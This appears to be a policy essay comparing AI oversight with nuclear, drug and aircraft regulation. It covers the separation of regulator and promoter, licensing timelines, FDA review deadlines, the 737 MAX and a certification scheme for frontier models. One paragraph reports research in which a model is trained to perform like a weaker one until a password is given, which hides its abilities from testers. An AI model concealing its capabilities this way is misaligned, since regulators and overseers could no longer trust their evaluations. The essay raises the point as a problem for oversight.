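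The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments and the regulator would enforce the rules. British MPs recommended much the same division that month. Under this arrangement, companies may become guarded with testers whose findings can lead to a fine. The final report of Australia's parliamentary inquiry, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), offers a partial remedy. It recommends that regulators should not be able to base penalties on what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This would protect incident reports, but apparently not evaluation results.

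Australia's distance from the leading developers, most of which are American or Chinese, is a harder problem. The inquiry wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. In October it advised that companies should be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they let security agencies see the models early, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The government is trying to attract such training partly because it expects to gain more influence over the companies, but the condition could persuade a company to train elsewhere.

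The inquiry suggests that companies could meet the requirements for models trained abroad through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then need fewer specialists of its own, but it would depend on foreign testers to share their findings. The American office has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in September the White House asked two companies to withhold models from the British institute.

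The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from, and how anyone would know they were capable. The inquiry's answer is to give the institute more money. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review it ordered after the breach. One is to consider making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. Ministers expect to publish the details of the standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce a bill in 2027. Until Parliament passes it, the existing regulators remain in charge.

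## Nuclear power: separating the regulator from the promoter

The Australian government hopes that AI companies will train models in Australia, and it is also writing the rules for those companies. For twenty years, one US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress broke up the agency in 1974, and the principle of separating the two jobs later became part of an international treaty.

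### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial reactors possible and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. The NRC later took over the safety work.

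The case for this arrangement was that most Americans who understood reactors in the 1950s worked for the AEC or its laboratories, and one agency could use them both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Supporters of a single AI body make much the same point about scarce experts. But an AEC official who found a serious fault in a common type of reactor would delay plants that the agency wanted built.

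The dispute over emergency cooling did the AEC the most harm. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests at a government laboratory in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water never reached the model core. The AEC then held public hearings on whether its requirements for these systems were good enough. The sessions took up six months between January 1972 and July 1973, and some of the AEC's own laboratory specialists testified that they had doubts. In December 1973 the agency announced stricter requirements.

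The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was able to correct itself, but this took two years and a public fight, and left it looking like an advocate for the reactors it was supposed to judge. In September 1974, a respected technical specialist at the Idaho laboratory publicly resigned and made serious allegations against the AEC.

Safety was one reason for the split, but the president also wanted an agency for research into all kinds of energy, and the AEC's chairman supported the idea. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development until it became part of the new Energy Department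 in 1977.

The NRC inherited the AEC's licensing power, its licensed reactors and its 1973 cooling requirements. It also inherited the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress had established in 1957. Only the NRC's five commissioners can issue a reactor licence, as Stein explains in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*.

The split did not immediately make reactors safe. In 1975, according to the NRC, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant started a fire while using a lit candle to look for air leaks. The Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979. Separation removes one reason for a regulator to be lenient, but the regulator still has to know what to look for.

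### Article 8

The Convention on Nuclear Safety turned the American decision into an international rule. Governments drafted it between 1992 and 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996, according to the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA. Article 8 requires two things of each country:

- a regulatory body with enough authority, competence, money and staff to do its job;
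- "an effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

The article allows a country to have one nuclear regulator or several, and a regulator may belong to a ministry as long as it is effectively separated from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Even a rule this flexible would be awkward for the European Commission if applied to AI, because the Commission both promotes European AI and enforces the AI Act.

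### What a single gate costs

An American company cannot build and run a commercial reactor without the NRC's approval. One way to shorten the process is to have a standard design certified first, so that anyone who later builds it can rely on the certification. NuScale Power applied to certify a small modular reactor, which factories can largely build in sections.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NuScale dates its 12,000-page application |
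| March 2017 | The NRC accepts the application for review |
| August 2020 | NRC staff finish the safety evaluation |
| January 2023 | The NRC publishes the rule that certifies the design |

The process took just over six years. The NRC finished the technical review within the 42 months it had planned. The rest of the time went to rulemaking, because certification takes the form of a federal regulation. The Department of Energy expected the rule by August 2021 (*NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*), but the NRC's final rule, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), came 17 months later.

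NuScale Power says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing its application for design certification. The NRC reports that its staff spent between 108,000 and 257,104 hours on each of six design certifications, with an average of 179,395. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average comes to about $57 million, roughly a ninth of what NuScale spent on preparation. The $500 million overstates the cost of regulation, because some of it paid for engineering that any careful company would have had to do. Even so, a government that cut only the review fees would leave most of the applicant's costs in place.

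Even after a design is certified, the company behind a plant needs a permit or licence to build it, which can take 30 months or longer, according to Utility Dive. If that review started only after certification, the two together would last at least eight and a half years. NuScale's second attempt, with a larger version of the design, went better, and the NRC approved it in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460*.

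### New deadlines and a dispute about independence

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up new reactors. The act lowered licensing fees and offered prizes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026), and directed the NRC to work faster.

Trump went much further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It begins with a complaint that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, and that it has authorised far fewer since. The comparison is a poor guide to the effect of the 1974 split, because the earlier period includes the NRC's first four years, and utilities later lost interest in new reactors for economic reasons too.

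The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and 12 months for continued operation of an existing one, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. This is an alternative to default clearance because the NRC loses income if it is late, but the reactor stays unlicensed. However, the money would run out on the hardest applications, which need the most work.

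A shorter deadline also means that a review needs more people. If one person does 1,500 hours of casework a year, the average design certification needs about 34 people for 42 months, or about 80 people for 18 months. The NRC is losing staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most senior people were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. Better use of existing evidence may reduce the hours, but they would have to fall by more than half for 34 people to finish in 18 months.

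The NRC rewrote several of its procedures in 2026 to fit the order:

- In October it allowed applicants to reuse analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Energy and Defense departments.
- In November it set limits of 18, 12 and 6 months for hearings in which opponents contest an application, depending on how complicated the case is. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that such hearings often used to take years. They will now start while the staff are still reviewing the application.
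- Later that month it proposed to confine the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the reviews that the law requires and to issues that are "novel or noteworthy". Unless significant objections arrive by 17 December, the committee will also lose its authority to recommend new rules and get a reply within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

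The first change bears directly on the old dispute because it gives more weight in the regulator's decisions to evidence from the Energy Department, the successor to the AEC's promotional half. The NRC says that it will still review every application independently and that applicants must meet the same standards. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists fear that the rule could let companies bypass civilian oversight, partly because some of the data may be classified.

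Stein describes how the dispute grew during 2025. In February an executive order told independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their regulatory decisions to the White House before finalizing them. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran to 2029. A member of the administration's cost-cutting team reportedly then said that the NRC would "rubberstamp" designs the Energy Department had already approved.

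Stein argues that the NRC was never independent of the rest of government, and that Congress instead gave it layers of independence and oversight. In Stein's view, independence from the industry matters most. That is fair as history, but the two kinds of independence are hard to separate when the government itself promotes the industry. If a president can remove a commissioner four years early, the other commissioners will know that when they vote on a reactor the president wants.

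### The British taskforce

In 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, set up a taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist who had once run the competition regulator. One of its main complaints was that Britain had too many nuclear regulators. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) made 47 recommendations and called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects.

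The diagnosis is that a single defence project can face up to six regulators, with none in charge and each able to halt the whole project. Officials are cautious because the system punishes failure but cannot reward success. Companies rarely push back because they fear delay and a bad reputation with the regulator, and many of their contracts cover whatever the work costs.

The main proposed remedy is to unify regulatory leadership in a Commission for Nuclear Regulation. It would have five full-time members under the Chief Nuclear Inspector, who runs the main safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The Commission would hold legal authority over safety, security, the environment, planning and some defence matters. Existing regulators would continue their daily work, but the Commission would make the final decision in substantial or disputed cases, within time limits.

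Fingleton supports it with worked examples, and they do not all point the same way.

| Example | What happened | Was the number of regulators to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos removal at Winfrith, a closed reactor site | After four years a change of regulator led to a new licence requirement. The work itself did not change, but it stopped for 12 months and cost £8.5 million more | Yes |
| Sizewell C, a new power station | A government minister and the Environment Agency assessed many of the same wildlife sites from the same studies | Yes |
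| A Japanese reactor design | ONR inspectors questioned how it lifted spent fuel. One alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. The original design passed in the end | No |
| A weapons factory | The operator argued for milder earthquake protection and saved about £94 million and nine months | No |
| Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction | £700 million on protecting fish | Mostly no |

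The larger costs come from how strict the rules are or how cautiously people apply them. A single decision-maker could be just as strict, since the trouble with the Japanese design arose within one regulator. The taskforce's other proposals address these problems better. It wanted the government to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable, and each regulator to give someone outside the team the job of challenging overcautious demands.

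There is also evidence that an arrangement lighter than a Commission can work. At Sellafield, the country's largest nuclear clean-up site, six organisations including ONR and the Environment Agency have met every quarter since 2014 to remove obstacles, with good results. Fingleton cites this in support of a lead regulator but concedes that the method has worked only where everyone already agreed on an urgent priority.

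The Commission's proposed duties would bring back the AEC's problem in a milder form. Its primary duty would be to protect workers and the public and to "enable" the deployment of nuclear technology, and a secondary duty would be to promote speed and low cost. Fingleton says safety decisions must stay free from outside intervention, but the people making them would have a legal duty to consider delivery.

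The taskforce was more cautious about which department the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) should answer to. ONR currently answers to the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no other interest in nuclear regulation. The energy department knows the subject better but promotes nuclear power. The taskforce cited the Convention on Nuclear Safety and left the question open.

#### Salmon and shad

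Environmental groups attacked the review mainly over fish protection at Hinkley Point C, which will draw in huge amounts of sea water for cooling. Fingleton says EDF, the French company building the plant, has spent £500 million on slow-flow intakes, £150 million on a system that returns fish to the sea and £50 million on a sound device to scare them off. EDF estimates from its modelling that each year these measures would save 0.083 salmon (one every twelve years), 528 twaite shad (a relative of the herring) and a few other fish.

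The Wildlife Trusts' *EDF makes distorted claims about Hinkley C fish deterrent* objects that the deterrent costs £50 million, not £700 million. Fingleton's own breakdown gives the same figure. If the small numbers of fish describe only what the sound device adds, they should be compared with its £50 million cost. The regional fisheries authority, D&S IFCA, complains that the review left out more than 4.6 million adult fish that the plant would kill. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Hinkley Point C and fish protection* replies that EDF counted only legally protected species because the others were outside the review's scope. Both fish counts can therefore be right, but the review gives only the one that makes the spending look absurd.

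Other critics questioned how the taskforce chose its evidence. CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, says in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the taskforce's review relies on extreme examples, many from outside the nuclear industry. One is a £100 million tunnel that shields about 300 bats from a railway. The taskforce had no environmental specialist. In February 2026 the heads of the main nature charities asked ministers to reject three of its recommendations (Bennett, McGrady and colleagues, 2026).

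One of the disputed recommendations would have let a nuclear developer skip the usual wildlife assessment by paying a fixed sum into a nature fund, perhaps £1 million an acre in the most protected areas. The Wildlife Trusts' *Why the Nuclear Regulatory Review is flawed* (2026) argues that money spent elsewhere cannot replace some habitats.

These objections also apply to the Commission. At present the Environment Agency can refuse a permit even if ONR is satisfied. Under a single decision-maker, five people chaired by the chief nuclear inspector would decide, and at most one of them might represent ecology. Much of the time saved by unified leadership comes from removing a veto, and the nature groups had reason to think it would be the environmental one.

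#### What the government has done

The government published its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), on 13 March 2026. It formally accepted all 47 recommendations, according to nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), which carries an account by ONR. But according to Hampshire & Isle of Wight Wildlife Trust's *From false choices to real risk*, it dropped the plan to overhaul the wildlife rules and promised new guidance on applying them.

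The Commission's planned role has also narrowed a little. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* describes a body that will resolve disagreements the individual regulators cannot settle, rather than one with the final say on all large decisions. It should be fully working by the summer of 2028, about two and a half years after the review, but it needs an act of Parliament first.

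The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has become lead regulator, a change that needed no new law. A group of six regulators began meeting in early 2026. It is too early to say whether projects are moving faster.

Progress on the rest is slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an analysis by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, which found that officials had made significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September, and that some promised clarifications were more than 90 days late. Both the prime minister and the energy secretary had changed by then. Ministers still aim to finish by the end of 2027 and to cut reactor design assessments to two years, according to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026).

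### What carries over to AI

Nuclear regulators can turn a judgement about safety into a dose target. British guidance treats a risk of death of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. Under the standard model of radiation risk, each sievert of dose adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a fatal cancer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year, which is ONR's target for the dose to anyone off the site from a plant in normal operation. The legal limit is 1 millisievert a year. The average person in Britain gets about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medicine.

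People dispute this calculation. Fingleton thinks the target is far too strict, and under the American order the NRC must reconsider the radiation model itself. But both sides know which number they are arguing about and can check it against decades of operating records. Engineers estimate the risk of an accident by working out how likely each pump or valve is to fail and combining the results. Campbell (2026) reports in *Navigating Nuclear* that a new American licensing route makes this kind of calculation central.

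The British AI Security Institute can report how often a model takes over a simulated network, but no accepted method yet converts that into a yearly chance of a disaster. An AI regulator that issued nuclear-style licences would therefore have no agreed standard to judge by. It could refuse or approve almost anything, and a court would find it hard to call the decision unreasonable.

The nuclear licensing timetable suits AI even less well. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 and had released two stronger generations by the end of November. Under the NRC's new 18-month limit, which the nuclear industry regards as fast, GPT-5.6 could still have been waiting for a decision at the end of 2027. The practice of certifying something once and then relying on that certification might be more useful to borrow. Because AI models change so quickly, a regulator would probably have to certify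 the developer's testing and security procedures instead, then do a short check of each new model.

The case for requiring approval before release is in one respect stronger for AI than for nuclear power. A regulator can shut down a dangerous reactor after it has opened, but it cannot shut down an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The British argument for merging decisions applies to AI only where several authorities already hold a veto. That is roughly the position in China, and it could become the position in the United States if Congress adds a licence to the Commerce Department's export powers. In Britain no authority can forbid the release of a frontier model, so there are no decisions to merge. For a government creating its first such power, the better lesson from Fingleton's cases is to have someone inside the regulator challenge its decisions from the start,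 because even a single regulator can make excessive demands, such as the 230-metre ramp.

The rule in article 8 is the easiest part to copy, because it depends on officials' incentives, not on physics. Applying it should also be less disruptive than it was in 1974. The AEC's laboratories had helped to develop the reactors it regulated, so splitting the agency meant dividing its scientists. Governments promote AI with subsidies, land for data centres and help with exports, and the people who do that work are not the ones who can test models. The American evaluator, CAISI, could stop being the industry's "primary point of contact" without losing any specialists.

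## Medicines and aircraft: who checks a product before it is sold

In the United States, no company may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, or a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does. People who want regulators to have approval power over AI models therefore often cite these agencies as precedents. Like nuclear regulators, both need more specialists than they can easily hire. The FDA charges drug companies fees and spends the money on its own reviewers, while the FAA authorises aircraft manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

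### How a drug gets approved

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a strep throat drug after its laboratory checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models that borrows from both agencies. In 1938 Congress required makers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. Gottheimer's bill would now apply this kind of default clearance to AI models.

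Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that rule, because an official had to work around the deadline to protect the public. In 1960 a company applied to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, repeatedly replied that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still blocking the application when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

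A 1962 law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, moved the burden of proof to the maker. A company now had to prove that its drug was safe and that it worked, normally with two well-controlled trials, and it could not sell the drug until the FDA said yes. The procedure today has five main steps:

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and in animals to find out how toxic it is and what dose to try.
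2. It asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, so default clearance survives at the stage where only volunteers are at risk.
3. It runs trials in three phases, which grow from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands of patients. Together they can take as long as a decade.
4. It submits all its results in a new drug application, and the FDA has 60 days to check that the file is complete enough to review.
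5. FDA specialists examine the data, and inspectors can visit factories and trial sites. The agency then approves the drug or tells the company what is missing.

A drug company, not the FDA, runs and pays for the trials. The agency then looks for faults in the evidence the company submits. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, builds and runs its own tests.

### What made reviews faster

In the late 1950s the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months, according to the Harvard News Office (2008), but approvals slowed as the agency added checks after thalidomide and other failures. By the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans waited longer than Europeans for the same medicines. They argued that an official who approves a harmful drug gets the blame, while nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. Fingleton made nearly the same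 complaint about British nuclear regulators.

A lack of federal funding contributed to a backlog of FDA applications in the late 1980s, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024). The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews and, in return, set deadlines that the agency had to meet for 90% of applications. Congress has renewed the law about every five years. The paper reports the median number of months from application to approval under each version of the law.

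| Period | All new drugs | Priority review | Standard review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to October 1992 (no fees) | 26.6 | 21.6 | 33.5 |
| 1992–1997 | 18.5 | 12.1 | 22.9 |
| 1997–2002 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| 2002–2007 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| 2007–2012 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| 2012–2017 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 2017–2022 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

The FDA aims to decide on priority drugs within 6 months and on the rest within 10 months. Priority drugs are mostly those expected to be a significant improvement for a serious condition. Since 2012, the review period for a new active ingredient has started after the 60-day check, so the targets are 8 and 12 months from submission. The medians in the last two rows equal these targets. The overall median fell from 10.6 to 8.1 months in the last period because more drugs qualified for priority, although neither kind of review got faster.

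These figures count against the argument that unified leadership makes reviews faster. The FDA had sole authority over drug approvals both when a typical review took more than two years and when it took eight months. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* also reports that speed varied widely between the agency's 12 review divisions from 2004 to 2012. A government that creates a single AI body but gives it little money should expect review times closer to those in the first row of the table than the last.

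It is harder to say how much of the gain came from money and how much from deadlines, because the 1992 law introduced both. Average annual fee income rose from $66 million in 1993–1997 to $820 million in 2013–2017, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020), a review in the medical journal *JAMA*.

The same review found that the total time from permission for trials to approval stayed at about eight years. If the FDA's part fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, the companies' part must have grown from about five years to about seven. Faster decisions were useful, but patients did not get a new compound any sooner after its first human trial. The total time could be shorter for AI models because tests on software take hours or weeks. Building the tests takes longer, as it did with Zero Energy, so a reviewer can save most of the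 time by having them ready before the models arrive.

#### Who pays

A company now pays $4,600,753 to submit an application with clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. It also pays $416,857 a year for a product already on the market. By law, the yearly fees provide 80% of the revenue and the application fees 20% (Federal Register, 2024). The programme's base revenue for 2027 is about $1.5 billion. In 2018, fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the staff who reviewed new drugs.

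Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues note that the FDA's reliance on fees has raised concerns about its independence. The FDA sets its fees by dividing the money it needs among the applications and products it expects, so it loses very little money by refusing one drug. The pressure comes when the law authorizing the fees is up for renewal. Congress has tied that authority to the FDA's record of meeting deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The present authority expires in September 2027, as FDA's *PDUFA VIII* notes, and without a new law most of the money for reviewers would stop.

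An AI reviewer that charged the FDA's application fee for twelve models a year would collect about $55 million, more than five times the American office's budget. The fee is minor for a company spending billions on AI, but it could deter a small one. Only a handful of frontier AI companies would pay it, so one of them could threaten to cut a large share of the reviewer's income by no longer submitting models. The FDA is less exposed to this because it collects fees from a whole industry.

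### Did faster reviews harm patients?

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two colleagues published a study of FDA review deadlines and drug safety. The study covered 313 drugs that the agency approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. Those 97 had a 14% rate of severe safety problems, compared with 3% for the other 216, according to KFF Health News. Carpenter concluded that drugs might be safer if the agency relied less on deadlines and more on steady growth in its resources.

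The FDA then published its own count, which used slightly different groups and found a weaker pattern.

| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 88 | 226 |
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| New boxed warning, the strongest kind | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The withdrawals are so few that if two of the five near the deadline had fallen outside it, the rate would have been about 3.5% in both groups. One of the five was Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 5.9 months and its maker withdrew in 2004.

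Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that drug review decisions pile up just before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed their analysis linking deadlines to safety problems. The pile-up seems well established, but its cause is less clear. Reviewers who are short of time may approve drugs without enough scrutiny, or the drugs that reach the deadline may be the difficult ones, which would have had more problems anyway. A body reviewing AI systems under a 30-day limit should expect the same pile-up and could at least publish how many of its decisions came in the last few days.

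The *JAMA* review also found that 80.6% of new drugs approved in 1995–1997 had at least two main trials behind them, but only 52.8% of those approved in 2015–2017 did. In 2018, 48 of 59 new drugs went through at least one programme to speed up development or review. Companies and the FDA therefore saved some time because the agency asked for less evidence, which is a separate choice from hiring more reviewers.

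Even careful review before approval misses many safety problems. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, cites research showing that about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning. This is largely because trials are too small to reliably detect rare side effects. In 2015–2017, the median number of patients in the trials behind an approval was 816. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing it among 816 patients is about 8%. Testing a chatbot that will have hundreds of millions of users poses the same problem on a larger scale, so a reviewer also needs reports of what happens after release.

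### Aircraft: the manufacturer's staff as inspectors

The FAA approves each new aircraft design through a process called type certification. The manufacturer proposes a design, agrees with the agency on the tests that will show it meets federal rules, and runs those tests on the ground and in flight. The rules for large airliners contain thousands of detailed conditions, including one that requires a way for cabin crew to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated.

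The FAA's certification service had more than 1,400 staff in 2023, far too few to check every condition on every aircraft. The law lets the agency delegate the work. The FAA now authorises a unit inside a company such as Boeing, and the unit's members decide on the FAA's behalf whether a part or system complies. The company employs and pays them. The FAA supervises the unit and chooses which decisions to keep for itself.

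There is a good argument for letting manufacturers' own engineers do some of the checking. The people who understand a wing best are usually those who designed it, and an agency that hired them all would leave manufacturers without them. The safety record is also strong. *Certified Safe* reports only two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But that figure leaves out accidents on foreign airlines, and the worst failure of American certification killed people in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

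#### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the agency reviewed mainly what was different. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, but the FAA specialists who needed to know did not get a full account. Two Boeing pilots misled the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need, so the manuals left the system out. Boeing had also persuaded the agency in 2014 to exempt the aircraft from a requirement on crew alerts.

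A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off the flight-control software MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

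Delegation contributed to this mistake in two ways. The manufacturer's employees who acted for the FAA had managers who wanted the aircraft finished on time and without costly new pilot training. The agency also had incomplete information about a system that affected several parts of the design, so nobody in government could judge the whole design. Having one national regulator made the mistake worse, because many other countries had relied on the FAA's approval. The foreign regulators that grounded the aircraft before the FAA did provided the second check that critics of unified leadership want to keep.

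Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at the large manufacturers, and give them advisers inside the agency.
- Managers who interfere with those employees' work face penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without the pilot.
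- The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The last change is the most useful for AI because it reserves review of the newest and least understood features for government staff. A company's employees can safely confirm that a familiar part meets a familiar rule. Boeing still had problems after the reform. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, a fault in manufacturing rather than design. The FAA grounded that version of the aircraft until airlines had inspected their planes.

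#### Why a separate board investigates accidents

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation, not the FAA. In 1974, Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department, which contains the FAA. An investigator who worked for the FAA would sometimes have to report that their own agency had approved a bad design or failed to inspect a factory.

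The US National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident, publishes it and makes recommendations, but it can't write rules or punish anyone. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to each recommendation it receives. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators led the inquiries into the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but the board advised the FAA in 2019 to re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond when several alarms sound at once. Because the board has no enforcement powers, companies and crews have less reason to be guarded with it.

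No government has an equivalent independent investigator for AI. After an incident the developer usually investigates itself, and in August 2026 the British institute had to examine a failure in its own hacking test. Britain's planned National Agentic Security Unit comes closest, but if ministers put it inside the institute, it would have to judge its colleagues when one of their tests goes wrong. Independent investigation also needs far less legislation than the power to approve products, because investigators mainly need incident reports and access to records.

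### Certifying a model like an aircraft

*Certified Safe* sets out what approval might look like for frontier models. It is based mainly on type certification and imagines a new federal agency with approval power:

1. Before training, a developer that plans to exceed a computing threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, asks for authorisation. It describes the model, estimates its abilities and shows how it will protect the model from thieves.
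2. During training, the agency lists the requirements the model must meet, and the developer plans tests to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the tests, and the agency verifies them and may repeat some.
4. If the model passes, the agency issues a card that says where and under what conditions the developer may release it.
5. After release, the developer must keep up its safety measures, and the agency can order a recall.

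The risk of theft before release is why the first step goes further than the American bills, which leave training alone unless something goes wrong.

The proposal sorts its difficulties by how hard they look. Those it rates as deep include writing a complete list of requirements, proving that a model meets them, keeping the delay tolerable, stopping a developer from secretly using an unapproved model, and setting the computing threshold. In 2024 it cost more than $150 million to train a model with the abilities that the threshold implies, and *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that this will cost only $1 million by 2028. Keeping the threshold fixed would then miss dangerous models, while lowering it would bring in hundreds of small developers.

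Cheating is also easier with software than with an aeroplane. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to perform like a weaker one until someone enters a password, so a regulator could test a model and still not see what it can do. The regulator would need to know that the model it tests is the one the developer trained and will release.

#### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Carpenter's research on drug deadlines suggested that the FDA was rushed. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying the FDA's methods would work poorly for frontier models. *Certified Safe* quotes several of their points.

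The most important doubt about reviewing AI like a drug concerns endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures, such as whether patients live longer. A drug reviewer can compare large groups of people and has decades of records on harms like heart failure. Even the rules for commercial rocket launches set a numerical limit on risk, of one expected casualty per 10,000 launches. AI has neither such records nor such a limit, which is also an obstacle to nuclear-style licences. Regulators also tend to guard against the kinds of harm they have already seen.

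Since 1992, the FDA has approved more than one in ten new drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as a shrinking tumour that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A test of an AI model's hacking ability on a simulated network is similar, because it stands in for real attacks. The FDA requires companies to confirm the benefit after approval, but the confirming trials often run late, and drugs approved this way are 3.5 times more likely to get a boxed warning. An AI regulator that relied on surrogates would need some way to make developers finish the follow-up testing, such as an approval that expires.

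Another problem is defining the product. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, whereas developers and their customers keep changing AI models. Reviewing only the changes saves a lot of work but is risky. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as an update, and one altered system turned out to matter more than its description suggested. A sensible rule would require repeating the tests for dangerous abilities after every large change, whatever the developer calls it, because rerunning an existing test on software costs little.

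The ease of copying AI models is an argument for requiring approval as much as against it. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine. Drug and aircraft regulators both depend on recalls like this, but a recall would fail for an open-weight model because people could keep their copies. A mistaken approval could not be undone, so the check before release would have to be better than anything the FDA does.

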